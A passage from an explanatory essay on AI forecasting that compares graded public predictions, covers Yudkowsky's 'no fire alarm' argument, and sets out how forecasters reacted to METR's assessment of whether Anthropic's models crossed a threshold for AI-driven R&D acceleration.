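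AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions. By September it had settled five, and only the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four that failed were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and that by 2025 AI would write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents and be smarter than any human.

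The two records are compatible. The ledger collects the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. Also, the prediction that came true was about a test result, while three of the four misses were about work. People who forecast from test scores seem to have underestimated how well AI would do on the next test, while overestimating its progress in the jobs that test resembles.

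Sceptics have made fewer testable predictions, but Marcus made one. He expected Anthropic's Mythos to complete under 20% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps under 10%. Claude Fable 5, a later model, had the best score in July at 16.1%, so he was probably right that Mythos would stay under 20%.

The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In April 2026 the group judged that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in its 2025 scenario, and in August at 70% to 90%. In November it concluded that AI's contribution to research was running five months ahead. The group often changes its forecast in response to evidence, so its latest date will probably change again.

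### Whether any milestone will settle the matter

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that people should not expect the evidence to become clear enough for everyone to agree that AGI is near. He begins with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the people who sat alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two actors in the room ignored it.

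Yudkowsky infers that a fire alarm's main use is social. Smoke is already good evidence of fire, but once an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else knows, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects no such signal for advanced AI. Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how far away it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky expects that until advanced AI is built, experts will be able to name things that AI still can't do, and each success will look less important once they understand how the system managed it. He concludes that people can't safely wait for agreement before they prepare, though he does not claim this shows that advanced AI is near.

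The reactions to METR's assessment are a fair test, because few results have looked more alarming. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Lifland and colleagues called for an urgent pause or slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was hardly surprised and found it odd that others were, since AI companies had been saying much the same. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Two weeks after the assessment, Kapoor commented on how much remained to be understood about open-ended tasks.

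Anthropic's safety policy had defined a kind of alarm in advance, a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's assessment to mean that it already had. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Careful people with access to much of the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached the point its policy describes.

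Yudkowsky's prediction has held so far, but it was a fairly safe one, because experts disagree about most difficult forecasts. Several forecasters publicly changed their dates by a year or more in a single month and cited a measurement as their reason, which fits his picture less well. They did not act as if they were waiting for others to show alarm first. But most of them already took the danger seriously, and his argument is about people who don't.

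The continuing disagreement is almost no evidence of how far away dangerous AI is, because both sides could find support for their views whether it were one year away or thirty. Sceptics could point to unreliable agents and poor judgment, and worried forecasters could point to rising scores and redacted data.
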